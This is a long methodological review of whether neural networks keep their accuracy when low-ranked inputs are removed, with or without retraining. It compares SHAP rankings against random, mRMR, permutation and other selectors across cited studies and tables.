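Corona-Bermúdez, Menchaca-Méndez and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Removing Low-relevance Features in Non-retrained Neural Networks*, tested how much removing inputs reduces a network's accuracy without retraining. They used seven public data sets with 15 to 181 inputs and removed inputs in steps of 10% until 40% remained.

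The researchers removed inputs from one of the networks, an MLP, by deleting weight columns and leaving the bias unchanged. This is correct for the numerical inputs because they were standardised, so deleting a column has the same effect as setting that input to its mean. The MLP received categories as one-hot columns, so removing a categorical variable had the same effect as setting all of its columns to zero.

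The other network was an FT-Transformer, which turns each input into a vector called a token. Attention then combines the tokens using weights that add up to 1. If a token is missing, the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.71 and 0.29 when the second token is absent. The network therefore needs no replacement value for a dropped input.

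The table shows the average loss in balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, over all the cut sizes. Each loss is a percentage of the model's balanced accuracy with all inputs, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Data set | Inputs | MLP, not retrained | FT-Transformer, not retrained | XGBoost, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| volkert | 181 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| jasmine | 145 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
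| nomao | 119 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| kr-vs-kp | 37 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| sylvine | 21 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| australian | 15 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| adult | 15 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Corona-Bermúdez and colleagues conclude that removing up to 60% of the inputs reduces performance by less than 10%. This is true of the averages, which include the smaller cuts. On volkert, the MLP's drop in performance averaged 9.6 with a standard deviation of 11.3, so some cuts must have reduced performance by far more than 10%.

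Removing fewer inputs did less harm. With 80% of the inputs kept, the MLP's balanced accuracy on test data rose slightly on four data sets, fell by 0.8 points on kr-vs-kp, and fell by more than four points on australian and adult. The australian test set has only about 138 examples, so the drop there amounts to roughly six examples. On adult, XGBoost also lost about three points despite retraining, which suggests that the removed inputs carried information that the remaining ones lacked.

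The study supports deleting a few weak inputs without retraining, but it did not test SHAP rankings. The rankings came from an F-test, a decision tree and a linear model. The retrained baseline was XGBoost, so the difference between 9.6% and 0.6% on volkert combines the effect of retraining with the effect of switching from a neural network to decision trees. A retrained MLP baseline would have separated the two effects.

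The results also do not show that omitting tokens is generally better than deleting columns, because the transformer lost less than the MLP on only two of the seven data sets. The evidence for omitting tokens is stronger for images. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, argue that blacking out part of an image biases a convolutional network's predictions, because the network slides filters across the whole picture. A vision transformer treats patches as tokens and can skip the missing ones. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which transformers still classify partly hidden images correctly, while the convolutional network ResNet-50 assigns them to plausible but wrong categories.

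### Do masked scores predict retrained scores?

In *TopoSHAP* (2026), Papillon and Miolane compare masking with retraining more directly. They study networks for data such as molecules, which consist of atoms, bonds and rings. These networks pass information along several routes, called neighbourhoods, such as the route from each bond to the atoms it joins. Each neighbourhood has its own module, so a researcher can switch off that module in a trained network or train a new network without it.

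Papillon and Miolane trained a separate network on each of the 64 subsets of six neighbourhoods. They repeated this for 12 combinations of data and settings, with three random seeds each, for 2,304 networks in total. They computed each neighbourhood's Shapley value from the performance of these networks. They then computed a second set of Shapley values by masking neighbourhoods in a single network trained for five passes through the data.

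The rank correlation between the two sets was only 0.23 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.52), and it ranged from −0.37 to 0.94 across the 12 combinations. Papillon and Miolane conclude that scores from a fixed network describe what that network relies on, and warn against using them to infer what a retrained network would need.

The method of comparison explains part of the disagreement. The masked network had trained only briefly, and its scores came from different data and usually a different performance measure. On one set of molecules, scoring the masked network by accuracy instead of logits changed the correlation from −0.37 to 0.89. Neighbourhoods are also parts of the network's architecture, not raw inputs, so the 0.23 figure doesn't carry over directly to columns in a table.

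Masking was still useful for choosing which networks to train. Papillon and Miolane started with 11 neighbourhoods and repeatedly removed the one whose absence hurt the masked network's accuracy least. They picked two of the resulting subsets, trained a network with each to completion and kept the better one. Compared with training networks with two random subsets, this gave higher average accuracy on eight of 11 data sets, the same on one and lower on two. They never selected by the Shapley ranking, citing the objections of Fryer and colleagues.

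### Remove and retrain

Researchers who evaluate explanation methods have debated retraining for years. To test whether a method finds the important pixels in images, they used to hide its top-ranked pixels and measure how much the network's accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the accuracy might fall because the network had never seen such damaged images. Their alternative, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

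1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five times for each share.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing random pixels.

A good method should cause a larger fall than random removal.

Retraining was clearly needed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of the intact test images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the same network's accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but networks trained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop came from the original network's lack of training on such images rather than from the lost information.

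They also showed that skipping retraining can make a bad ranking look good. They fitted a linear model to generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the outcome. Then they removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if those inputs were important, because a shared disturbance affected all 16 inputs and a model can use the uninformative ones to subtract it from the others. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative inputs.

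Three common methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better under ROAR than a random ranking, and often did worse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to Deep SHAP on a set of small images, and accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the top-ranked pixels had been removed. Deep SHAP may rank pixels badly, or the remaining pixels may carry much the same information as the removed ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall under ROAR until every input in a redundant group has been removed.

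Later work found other faults in the test. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues show that the shape of the hidden area can reveal the class. If a method hides a bird-shaped area, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that their remedy fills in the hidden pixels with noisy interpolated values, so that the network can't detect where the hole was.

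Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR scores often improved after they processed the importance maps in ways that can't add information about the network. They attribute this to a bias towards blurry masks, which also affects the version by Rong and colleagues.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that a pixel that counts against the correct class gets a negative score, so removing pixels from the highest score to the lowest removes it last, even though it can still help a retrained network recognise the class. They propose ranking pixels by the absolute size of their scores, or keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining on those. When they kept the top-ranked pixels, Integrated Gradients did better than two simpler gradient methods on three small image data sets. Cai and colleagues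 treat this as a sign that the test works, because theory favours Integrated Gradients, but that argument depends on accepting the theory. Hooker and colleagues had already tried the same kind of test and found that it hardly distinguished between methods.

Pruning columns by mean absolute SHAP avoids several of these faults. It removes the same columns from every example, so the pattern of missing inputs can't reveal the class, and the scores have no signs. Redundancy among inputs remains a problem. Keeping the top-ranked inputs and retraining is exactly the procedure that someone pruning a network wants to evaluate, even if it is a weak test for comparing explanation methods.

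### Fine-tuning instead of starting again

Fine-tuning is a compromise between masking and training from scratch. It starts from the trained weights, masks the dropped inputs and continues training for a short time. In the example with two identical inputs, the network starts with a weight of 0.5 on *x*₁ and only has to raise it to 1.

If someone deletes the temperature column without the bias correction, the unit described earlier outputs 0 on every example. The gradient of its weights is then also 0, so further training can't reactivate the unit.

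*Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (Sun and Raskutti, 2024) replaces each dropped input with its average, continues training from the original weights, and stops when validation error no longer improves. It proves that, for sufficiently wide networks and under further assumptions, the fine-tuned network's predictions approach the best possible from the remaining inputs as the number of examples grows. In simulations with correlated inputs, masking an input without further training increasingly overstated its importance as the correlation rose, while fine-tuning stayed accurate.

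They also predicted a gas turbine's nitrogen oxide emissions from nine sensor readings. Fine-tuning gave importance scores close to those from full retraining, while masking often gave scores that were too high. In a simulation with ten inputs, estimating Shapley values by fine-tuning was two to three times faster than by retraining.

Gao and colleagues update the trained network without further gradient descent. Their method, lazy training, approximates the network as a linear function of small changes to its trained weights, then finds the best changes with a ridge regression, which penalises large ones. With 1,000 examples and four inputs, it was as accurate as retraining and took 0.6 seconds instead of 7.5. With 5,000 examples, Sun and Raskutti found it similar in precision to fine-tuning but much slower, because choosing the penalty requires repeated fits. Singh, Pennella and colleagues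 extend the method to yes/no outcomes in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) and also report that it takes less computation than retraining.

Retraining only part of the network saves the most compute. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned just the final layer of image classifiers, using 10% of the training data. With 10% of the usual epochs as well, this takes a hundredth of the compute of full retraining. Freezing the other layers keeps the network close to the original, which suits their aim of judging explanations. This method is less suitable for finding out whether a network needs an input, because the frozen first layer can't shift weight from a dropped input to a correlated one.

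Fine-tuning is least reliable for measuring an input the network doesn't need. Sun and Raskutti built 95% confidence intervals for the increase in error after removing an input. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time when the input carried some information of its own. When the input was an exact copy of another, so that the true increase was zero, they contained it much less often. For such cases, Sun and Raskutti recommend using separate data for the full and the reduced network, which leaves fewer examples for training each one.

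## Do networks pruned by SHAP keep their accuracy, and would another method do as well?

Neural networks usually keep most of their accuracy when a researcher drops the lowest-ranked inputs and retrains, if the cut is moderate. It is much less clear that the SHAP ranking is the reason. Other rankings often do about as well, and in one experiment SHAP did no better than random lists of inputs.

### How far the cut can go

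An and colleagues judged their networks by top-20 recall. The network ranks each patient's mutated protein fragments, and the score is the share of all immune-provoking fragments that land in a patient's top 20. They chose 20 because most mRNA vaccines carry no more than 20 fragments. The test data contained 96 immune-provoking fragments from 42 patients. The best network with all 31 inputs placed 51 of them in the top 20, compared with a previous best of 45.

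Retraining on the 15 inputs with the highest SHAP scores did not significantly reduce recall. These inputs also gave better recall than the 15 with the largest first-layer weights. The two rankings differed most on binding stability and on whether the mutation is at an anchor, a position where the fragment attaches to the molecule that displays it. Both inputs ranked high by SHAP and much lower by weight. However, first-layer weights are a weak baseline, because later layers can amplify or suppress the first layer's outputs.

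An and colleagues then removed the remaining inputs one at a time, and recall fell sharply when they went from seven inputs to six. They conclude that the top seven are the most critical for the prediction. The drop shows that the seventh input matters when the network has only the other six, but not that these seven are the best set, because the experiment removed inputs in only one order.

Ansari, Gall and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring properties of dust in supernovae with neural networks*, found a similar pattern. Their network takes a supernova's brightness through 37 filters of the James Webb Space Telescope, along with its redshift (a measure of distance), and predicts the mass, temperature and type of the surrounding dust. They trained it on 193,536 simulated supernovae. In each of 11 rounds, they computed Deep SHAP scores for 1,000 examples, dropped the three lowest-scoring filters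 and retrained. The errors stayed roughly level for eight rounds, down to 13 filters, and then rose. The temperature error grew from about 58 K to 240 K by the last round, when four filters remained.

For their most realistic setting, which has varying distances and noisy measurements, Ansari and colleagues give a minimum list of ten filters. They report a typical error of about 0.12 dex for dust mass, which is a factor of 1.3, and 38 K for temperature. These figures cover only the 7% of test predictions that met their reliability criterion, which uses the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. Counting the rest as well gives a much larger loss:

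| Result on the noisy test data | 13 filters | 10 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Mass error, all predictions | 0.31 dex (a factor of 2.1) | 0.55 dex (a factor of 3.6) |
| Temperature error, all predictions | 60 K | 79 K |
| Mixed dust identified correctly | 75% | 63% |
| Share of predictions counted as reliable | 12% | 7% |

The minimum list also depended on the setting. It had 7 filters with all supernovae at the same distance, 13 with varying distances, and 10 with added noise. Only three filters appear in all three lists. Neighbouring filters measure similar light, so one can often replace another, and a small change in the data can determine which one is kept.

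### Random lists of inputs

A researcher can test whether a SHAP ranking helps by retraining the network on perhaps 50 random sets of inputs, each the same size as the SHAP set. If the network with the SHAP set beats nearly all the others, the ranking has picked out useful inputs. If it falls in the middle, most sets of that size would have worked about as well. Hooker and colleagues included random removal in their test of image explanations, but neither An and colleagues nor Ansari and colleagues compared their sets with random ones.

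Wilkerson, Leake and Crandall (2022), in *Leveraging SHAP and CBR for Dimensionality Reduction on the Psychology Prediction Dataset*, compared SHAP with random selection and case-based search for pruning the inputs of an MLP that screens people for depression. The SHAP method dropped the lowest-scoring input, measured the accuracy, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no more inputs could be removed. It then returned the most accurate list of inputs it had found. The random method drew 100 or 1,000 lists and also returned the most accurate. Case-based search favoured lists that were unlike earlier ones or resembled lists that had done well.

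| Method | Average accuracy of the returned list |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 50.8% |
| SHAP, one input at a time | 53.0% |
| Best of 100 random lists | 53.5% |
| Best of 1,000 random lists | 56.4% |
| Case-based search, 1,000 lists | 55.9% |
| Case-based search weighted by SHAP, 1,000 lists | 56.9% |

These are averages over 25 to 30 trials, and the pruned networks' accuracy varied by one to two points between trials. SHAP elimination and the random search both improved on the unpruned network. The fairest comparison is with 100 random lists, because SHAP elimination also tried dozens of lists, and the two results are almost equal. Weighting the random draws by SHAP score didn't help, since accuracy with 1,000 lists was 56.4% with or without the weights.

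Some of every gain in the table probably arises because Wilkerson and colleagues chose the list with the highest accuracy and reported that same accuracy. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 lists on 200 examples each, and every list has a true accuracy of 50%. The measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points from chance alone, and if the measurements were independent, the best would be about 61%. Real lists share many inputs, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of lists tried. Testing the chosen lists on new patients would show how much of each gain is real.

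### Other selectors on the same network

mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) is a stronger competitor to SHAP than first-layer weights are, and it needs no trained network. It chooses inputs that share information with the outcome and penalises overlap with those already chosen. *An interpretable neural network for outcome prediction in traumatic brain injury* (2022) compares SHAP with mRMR on four versions of a network. Each entry is the average AUC, with its spread in parentheses.

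| Version of the network | All 58 inputs | SHAP inputs | mRMR inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.786 (0.027) | 0.794 (0.039) | 0.793 (0.039) |
| ℓ1 sparsity penalty | 0.765 (0.022) | 0.788 (0.033) | 0.794 (0.041) |
| ℓ0 sparsity penalty | 0.784 (0.030) | 0.799 (0.035) | 0.797 (0.041) |
| Fewer rules | 0.775 (0.022) | 0.784 (0.037) | 0.784 (0.042) |

Both shorter input lists did at least as well as the full list in every version. Averaged over the four versions, the AUC was 0.791 with SHAP, 0.792 with mRMR and 0.778 with all the inputs. SHAP was ahead in two versions, mRMR in one, and they tied in one. Pruning may have helped slightly, but there is no sign that the choice of method mattered.

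Zhao, Liu and Parilina (2025), in *Strategic Inputs*, found that a Shapley ranking partly failed. They trained an MLP and TabM, which combines many MLPs that share most of their weights, each with and without a special encoding of numerical inputs. For ten public data sets, they scored the inputs after a short first training run, kept the top 80% and trained again, with three random seeds.

ShapG is closer to SAGE than to standard SHAP because it replaces absent inputs with a reference value such as the mean, considers only combinations within small groups of related inputs, and divides up the reduction in error instead of the output. It was compared with permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much worse the network predicts.

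On the five classification data sets, dropping a fifth of the inputs lowered accuracy by less than 4% on average with either method. ShapG did clearly better on two of them and permutation importance on one. On the five regression data sets, pruning with ShapG often lowered *R*², the share of the outcome's variance that the network explains, by more than 10%, while permutation importance gave much more stable results. Two of the worst cases for ShapG were house price data sets with only eight and 16 inputs. The smaller one is the California data, where leave-one-out importance kept seven of the eight inputs in Zheng and Raskutti's experiments. With so little redundancy, removing one wrong input does a lot of damage.

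These results don't show whether standard SHAP would have failed too, because stopping the first network early, the reference values and the restricted groups could each have distorted the scores. But they do show that a Shapley-type ranking can do worse than a much simpler method, even when the cut is small and the network is retrained.

### Data sets with a known answer

Real data seldom reveal which inputs are truly needed. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, therefore built data sets in which a few inputs determine the outcome and the rest are random decoys. Each had 1,000 examples and between two and 2,048 inputs. They used four main rules:

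- **Ring:** the outcome is positive if two inputs, plotted as a point, fall inside a ring.
- **XOR:** the outcome is positive if one input is above the middle of its range and the other is below.
- **Ring or XOR:** satisfying either rule is enough, with two separate inputs for each.
- **Ring, XOR or sum:** a high sum of two further inputs, with some noise, is also enough.

They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 16 units and scored its inputs with Shapley values estimated from a sample of random orderings of the inputs. They replaced absent inputs with zero, the middle of the range. The table shows the share of the relevant inputs that each method ranked at the very top, averaged over the different numbers of decoys. The first row gives the share expected from a random ranking, calculated from the sizes of the data sets.

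| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring or XOR | Ring, XOR or sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Shapley sampling, MLP | 24% | 52% | 35% | 55% |
| LassoNet, a network with built-in selection | 35% | 82% | 45% | 64% |
| mRMR | 100% | 13% | 82% | 75% |
| Random forest's own importance | 100% | 55% | 89% | 85% |
| SHAP, random forest | 100% | 40% | 82% | 78% |

On the ring data, the Shapley ranking of the MLP was barely better than a random order, mainly because the network itself predicted poorly. With more than 32 inputs, every model except the random forest predicted the ring outcome little better than a coin toss, and no method can extract a good ranking from a network that has learned nothing. The ten attribution methods that Passemiers and colleagues applied to the MLP all scored between 23% and 27% on this data, so replacing SHAP with another attribution method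 would have changed little.

Networks did better than trees on the XOR rule, because a tree chooses one input at a time and neither of the two relevant inputs predicts anything alone. In a fifth data set, where some inputs correlated with the outcome without causing it, no method found more than 29% of the seven true causes. Passemiers and colleagues used one small architecture and few examples, so we can't tell from their results how a well-trained modern network would do. The results do suggest checking, before any pruning, whether the network with all its inputs predicts clearly better than chance.

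The same kind of task becomes easy with more examples per input. In *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026) tested an XOR rule with 500 examples and 50 inputs, or ten examples per input. Every method they tried, including Gradient SHAP, found both relevant inputs in all 11 data splits. The hardest data set of Passemiers and colleagues had about one example for every two inputs.

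Their own method puts an extra layer in front of a trained network. The layer multiplies each input by a weight that starts at 1, and a penalty pushes the weights towards zero. Training adjusts only these weights, and their final values serve as importance scores. A second artificial data set had 100 inputs, 30 of which carried information. Of the 30 inputs the layer ranked highest, 91% carried information. Gradient SHAP and the other explanation methods reached 96% to 99%, and a similar layer trained with the network from the start reached 100%.

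The order reversed on a real liver cancer data set, which has 22,284 gene measurements for only 48 tissue samples. When Suwa and colleagues repeated the ranking on different splits, two top-100 lists from Gradient SHAP shared about 22 genes on average, while two lists from the new layer shared about 64. Stable lists aren't necessarily correct, and accuracy on this data is weak evidence because the 10% test split contains only about five samples.

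Suwa and colleagues also set the top-ranked inputs to zero, and accuracy fell by a similar amount for all the methods. This shows that the top inputs matter to the trained network, but a researcher who prunes needs to know whether the bottom ones can be removed. They did not retrain on the shorter lists.

### Simple tests and their limits

The selection methods that need the least computation evaluate each input separately. The ANOVA F-test, for example, compares an input's average across the classes and keeps the inputs whose averages differ most. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues, 2023) measures how well such tests work for neural networks. It does not include SHAP, but its results provide a baseline for SHAP rankings to beat.

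They took 12 real data sets and added three kinds of extra columns: random noise, noisy copies of real inputs, and products of two real inputs. Each method then chose as many inputs as the data set originally had, and they trained networks on those inputs with ten random seeds. The table gives the average rank (1 is best) of four of the nine options for an MLP when 75% of the columns were extra.

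| Selection method | Random noise | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| One-at-a-time test | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| XGBoost importance | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Deep Lasso trains a network with a penalty on the gradient of its error with respect to each input, so the network learns to ignore inputs it doesn't need.

Pruning helped a lot when the extra columns were pure noise. On a data set of product categories, the one-at-a-time test raised the MLP's accuracy from 74.9% to 80.6%. This simple test did as well there as the sophisticated methods, so a SHAP ranking's ability to remove noise columns doesn't show that it is better than a method that needs much less computation.

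The simple test did badly when the extra columns were related to real ones. On forest-cover data with added products, it cut the MLP's accuracy from 96.9% to 48.8%, probably because it kept many columns that repeated each other. XGBoost's ranking did almost as badly on another data set with added products, cutting accuracy from 95.2% to 45.9%, so a ranking from trees isn't a safe substitute for one from the network. A comparison between SHAP and its rivals would be most informative in these cases.

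### Evidence from trees

Most direct comparisons between SHAP and other feature-selection methods use decision trees, so their results may not hold for neural networks.

In *ReSHAPe*, Perniciano, Cau and colleagues (2026) reduced 285 measurements of texture, shape and brightness in medical images to 25. They tested four tree-based models and a linear classifier. One method dropped the input with the lowest SHAP score, retrained the model and repeated. ReSHAPe removes highly correlated inputs first, then does the same. The table shows the weighted F1 score averaged over the five models.

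| Images | All 285 | ANOVA | Mutual information | SHAP alone | ReSHAPe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blood cells | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

SHAP alone matched the full list on the chest and blood data, while ANOVA and mutual information, which both score inputs one at a time, lost four to nine points. The blood result is the most convincing because its test set has about 3,400 images. The breast test set has about 156, and its results vary widely. SHAP selection cut one decision tree's score from 0.75 to 0.51, while mutual information raised it to 0.83.

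SHAP had two advantages in this comparison. Measures that score each input separately can fill a list of 25 with near-copies, and only the SHAP procedure re-ranked the inputs after each removal. The re-ranking was slow. On the blood data, SHAP elimination with one of the tree models took six and a half days on a laptop-class processor, compared with 28 hours for ReSHAPe and about one second for ANOVA.

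Trees also have built-in importance scores, which add up how much each input improves the splits. *Feature selection strategies* (2024) lists the top 15 inputs by SHAP and by built-in importance for Extra Trees, an ensemble of trees with randomised splits. The two lists share 13 inputs. The top ten are the same in both lists, though in a different order, so a researcher who kept ten would have trained on the same inputs with either ranking.

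### Why easy data makes any ranking look good

Plechta (2025), in *Feature Reduction in Random Forests with SHAP-Based Importance Scores*, removed inputs from data on company bankruptcies. Accuracy was 96.7% with all 95 inputs, 97.0% with six and 96.5% with one. Plechta reads this as a sign that the inputs are redundant. Another explanation is that bankruptcies are rare. If 3% of the companies went bankrupt, a model that always predicts survival would be right 97% of the time without using any inputs, and accuracy would stay level whichever inputs were removed. A measure of how many bankruptcies the models found, such as recall, would show whether they learned anything.

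Redundancy has a similar effect even with a good measure. Three hypothetical data sets with 100 inputs each illustrate this. In the first, every input is the same signal plus its own noise, with equal variances, and the outcome is the signal. In the second, ten independent signals contribute equally to the outcome, and each appears as ten identical inputs. In the third, the same ten signals appear once each, and the other 90 inputs are noise. The table shows how much of the outcome's variance the best possible prediction explains using a random list of inputs and using the best list of the same length.

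| Data set | Random 10 | Best 10 | Random 30 | Best 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 100 noisy copies | 91% | 91% | 97% | 97% |
| Ten signals, ten copies each | 67% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Ten signals, 90 noise columns | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

On the first data set, all lists of the same length are equally good, so a ranking and its reverse would give the same accuracy. On the second, when 30 inputs are kept, the best list is only two points more accurate than a random one. A study that cut either data set from 100 inputs to 30 could truthfully report that its method removed 70% of the inputs with almost no loss. On the third data set, a good method would be easy to tell from a bad one.

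The supernova data may resemble the first two cases, because many filters sample the same smooth spectrum. An evenly spaced set of 13 filters would have been another natural comparison for the SHAP list. The flat part of an accuracy curve therefore shows mainly how redundant the inputs are. It shows that a shorter list exists, which is useful for saving measurements, but not that SHAP was needed to find it. Corona-Bermúdez and colleagues, who didn't use SHAP, also found that the first cuts did the least harm.

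### Did the test data influence the cut?

An accuracy figure is trustworthy only if the test data had no influence on the choice of inputs. As with the p-values discussed earlier, choosing and testing on the same data favors inputs that happened to fit the noise. The risk is greatest with many inputs and few examples. If all 22,284 genes in the liver data were independent and unrelated to the diagnosis, the strongest correlation between any gene and the diagnosis would still be about 0.56 across the 48 samples.

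Perniciano and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the correlations, the scaling and the SHAP scores on the training images alone and fixing the final number of inputs at 25. An and colleagues' design is weaker. They trained 20 networks with all the inputs and computed SHAP scores for the best one. If they picked that network by its recall on the test patients, those patients also influenced which inputs ranked highly. They chose to keep seven inputs based on the curve of recall as they removed inputs, without using separate validation data. Ansari and colleagues chose their minimum list partly by the share of reliable predictions on the test set, but they had almost 50,000 simulated test examples, so chance could have affected the choice only slightly.

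Nested cross-validation solves the problem for small data sets. The researcher sets aside one part of the data and splits the rest again to train the network, rank the inputs and choose the cut. The researcher then tests the final network once on the part set aside, and repeats the whole process with a different part each time. The lists will differ between rounds, and how much they differ also shows how stable the selection is.

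### How many training runs?

A network's accuracy varies with its random seed, even when the inputs are the same. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.8 points. With ten runs each it is 0.45, and with 30 it is 0.26. Three runs per method are therefore too few to reliably detect a half-point difference between selection methods, and even 30 are barely enough.

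An and colleagues trained 30 networks for each list and reported the lowest, average and highest recall, which is more informative than what most studies report. Cherepanova and colleagues used ten seeds, and Zhao and colleagues used three. Ansari and colleagues describe a single sequence of networks, whose mass error departed from its usual level in the second round for no obvious reason. Plechta fixed the random seed, and Perniciano and colleagues report results from one fixed split without any measure of spread.

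Comparing best runs is riskier than comparing averages, because the best score tends to rise with the number of runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 30 runs is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is about 1.5 above. An and colleagues report that their best network with 15 inputs beat logistic regression and XGBoost with all 31. They trained 30 networks for each list of inputs but ran each of the other two models only ten times, which gave the network an advantage of about half a standard deviation. The test set contains only 96 relevant fragments, so at a recall of 53%, sampling variation gives a standard error of about five points, or five fragments.

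### Subgroups and new conditions

Pruning can greatly reduce accuracy for a small group while barely changing the overall score. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for 5% of patients and stays the same for the others, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, about the size of the variation between trials in the depression experiment. Comparing the full and pruned networks separately for each group reveals such a loss, provided each group has enough test examples.

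It also matters whether a pruned network stays accurate under new conditions. An and colleagues tested fragments from three sources. With all 31 inputs, their network clearly beat the older models on the source that had also supplied the training data, but showed no marked advantage on the other two. Their pruning results give one recall figure for each list of inputs, so a loss on only those two sources could go unnoticed. Ansari and colleagues went beyond simulation and applied their method to a real supernova, SN 1987A, where the results agreed well with those of standard fitting methods. A single object isn't enough to tell how often the shorter list would fail on real observations.

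Redundant inputs can also serve as backups, a benefit that doesn't show up when the test data resemble the training data. Suppose two sensors record the same quantity almost perfectly, and a network averages them. Dropping one sensor and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. But if the remaining sensor later drifts by one unit, the pruned network's estimate is off by one unit instead of half a unit, which makes its squared error four times as large as the original network's.
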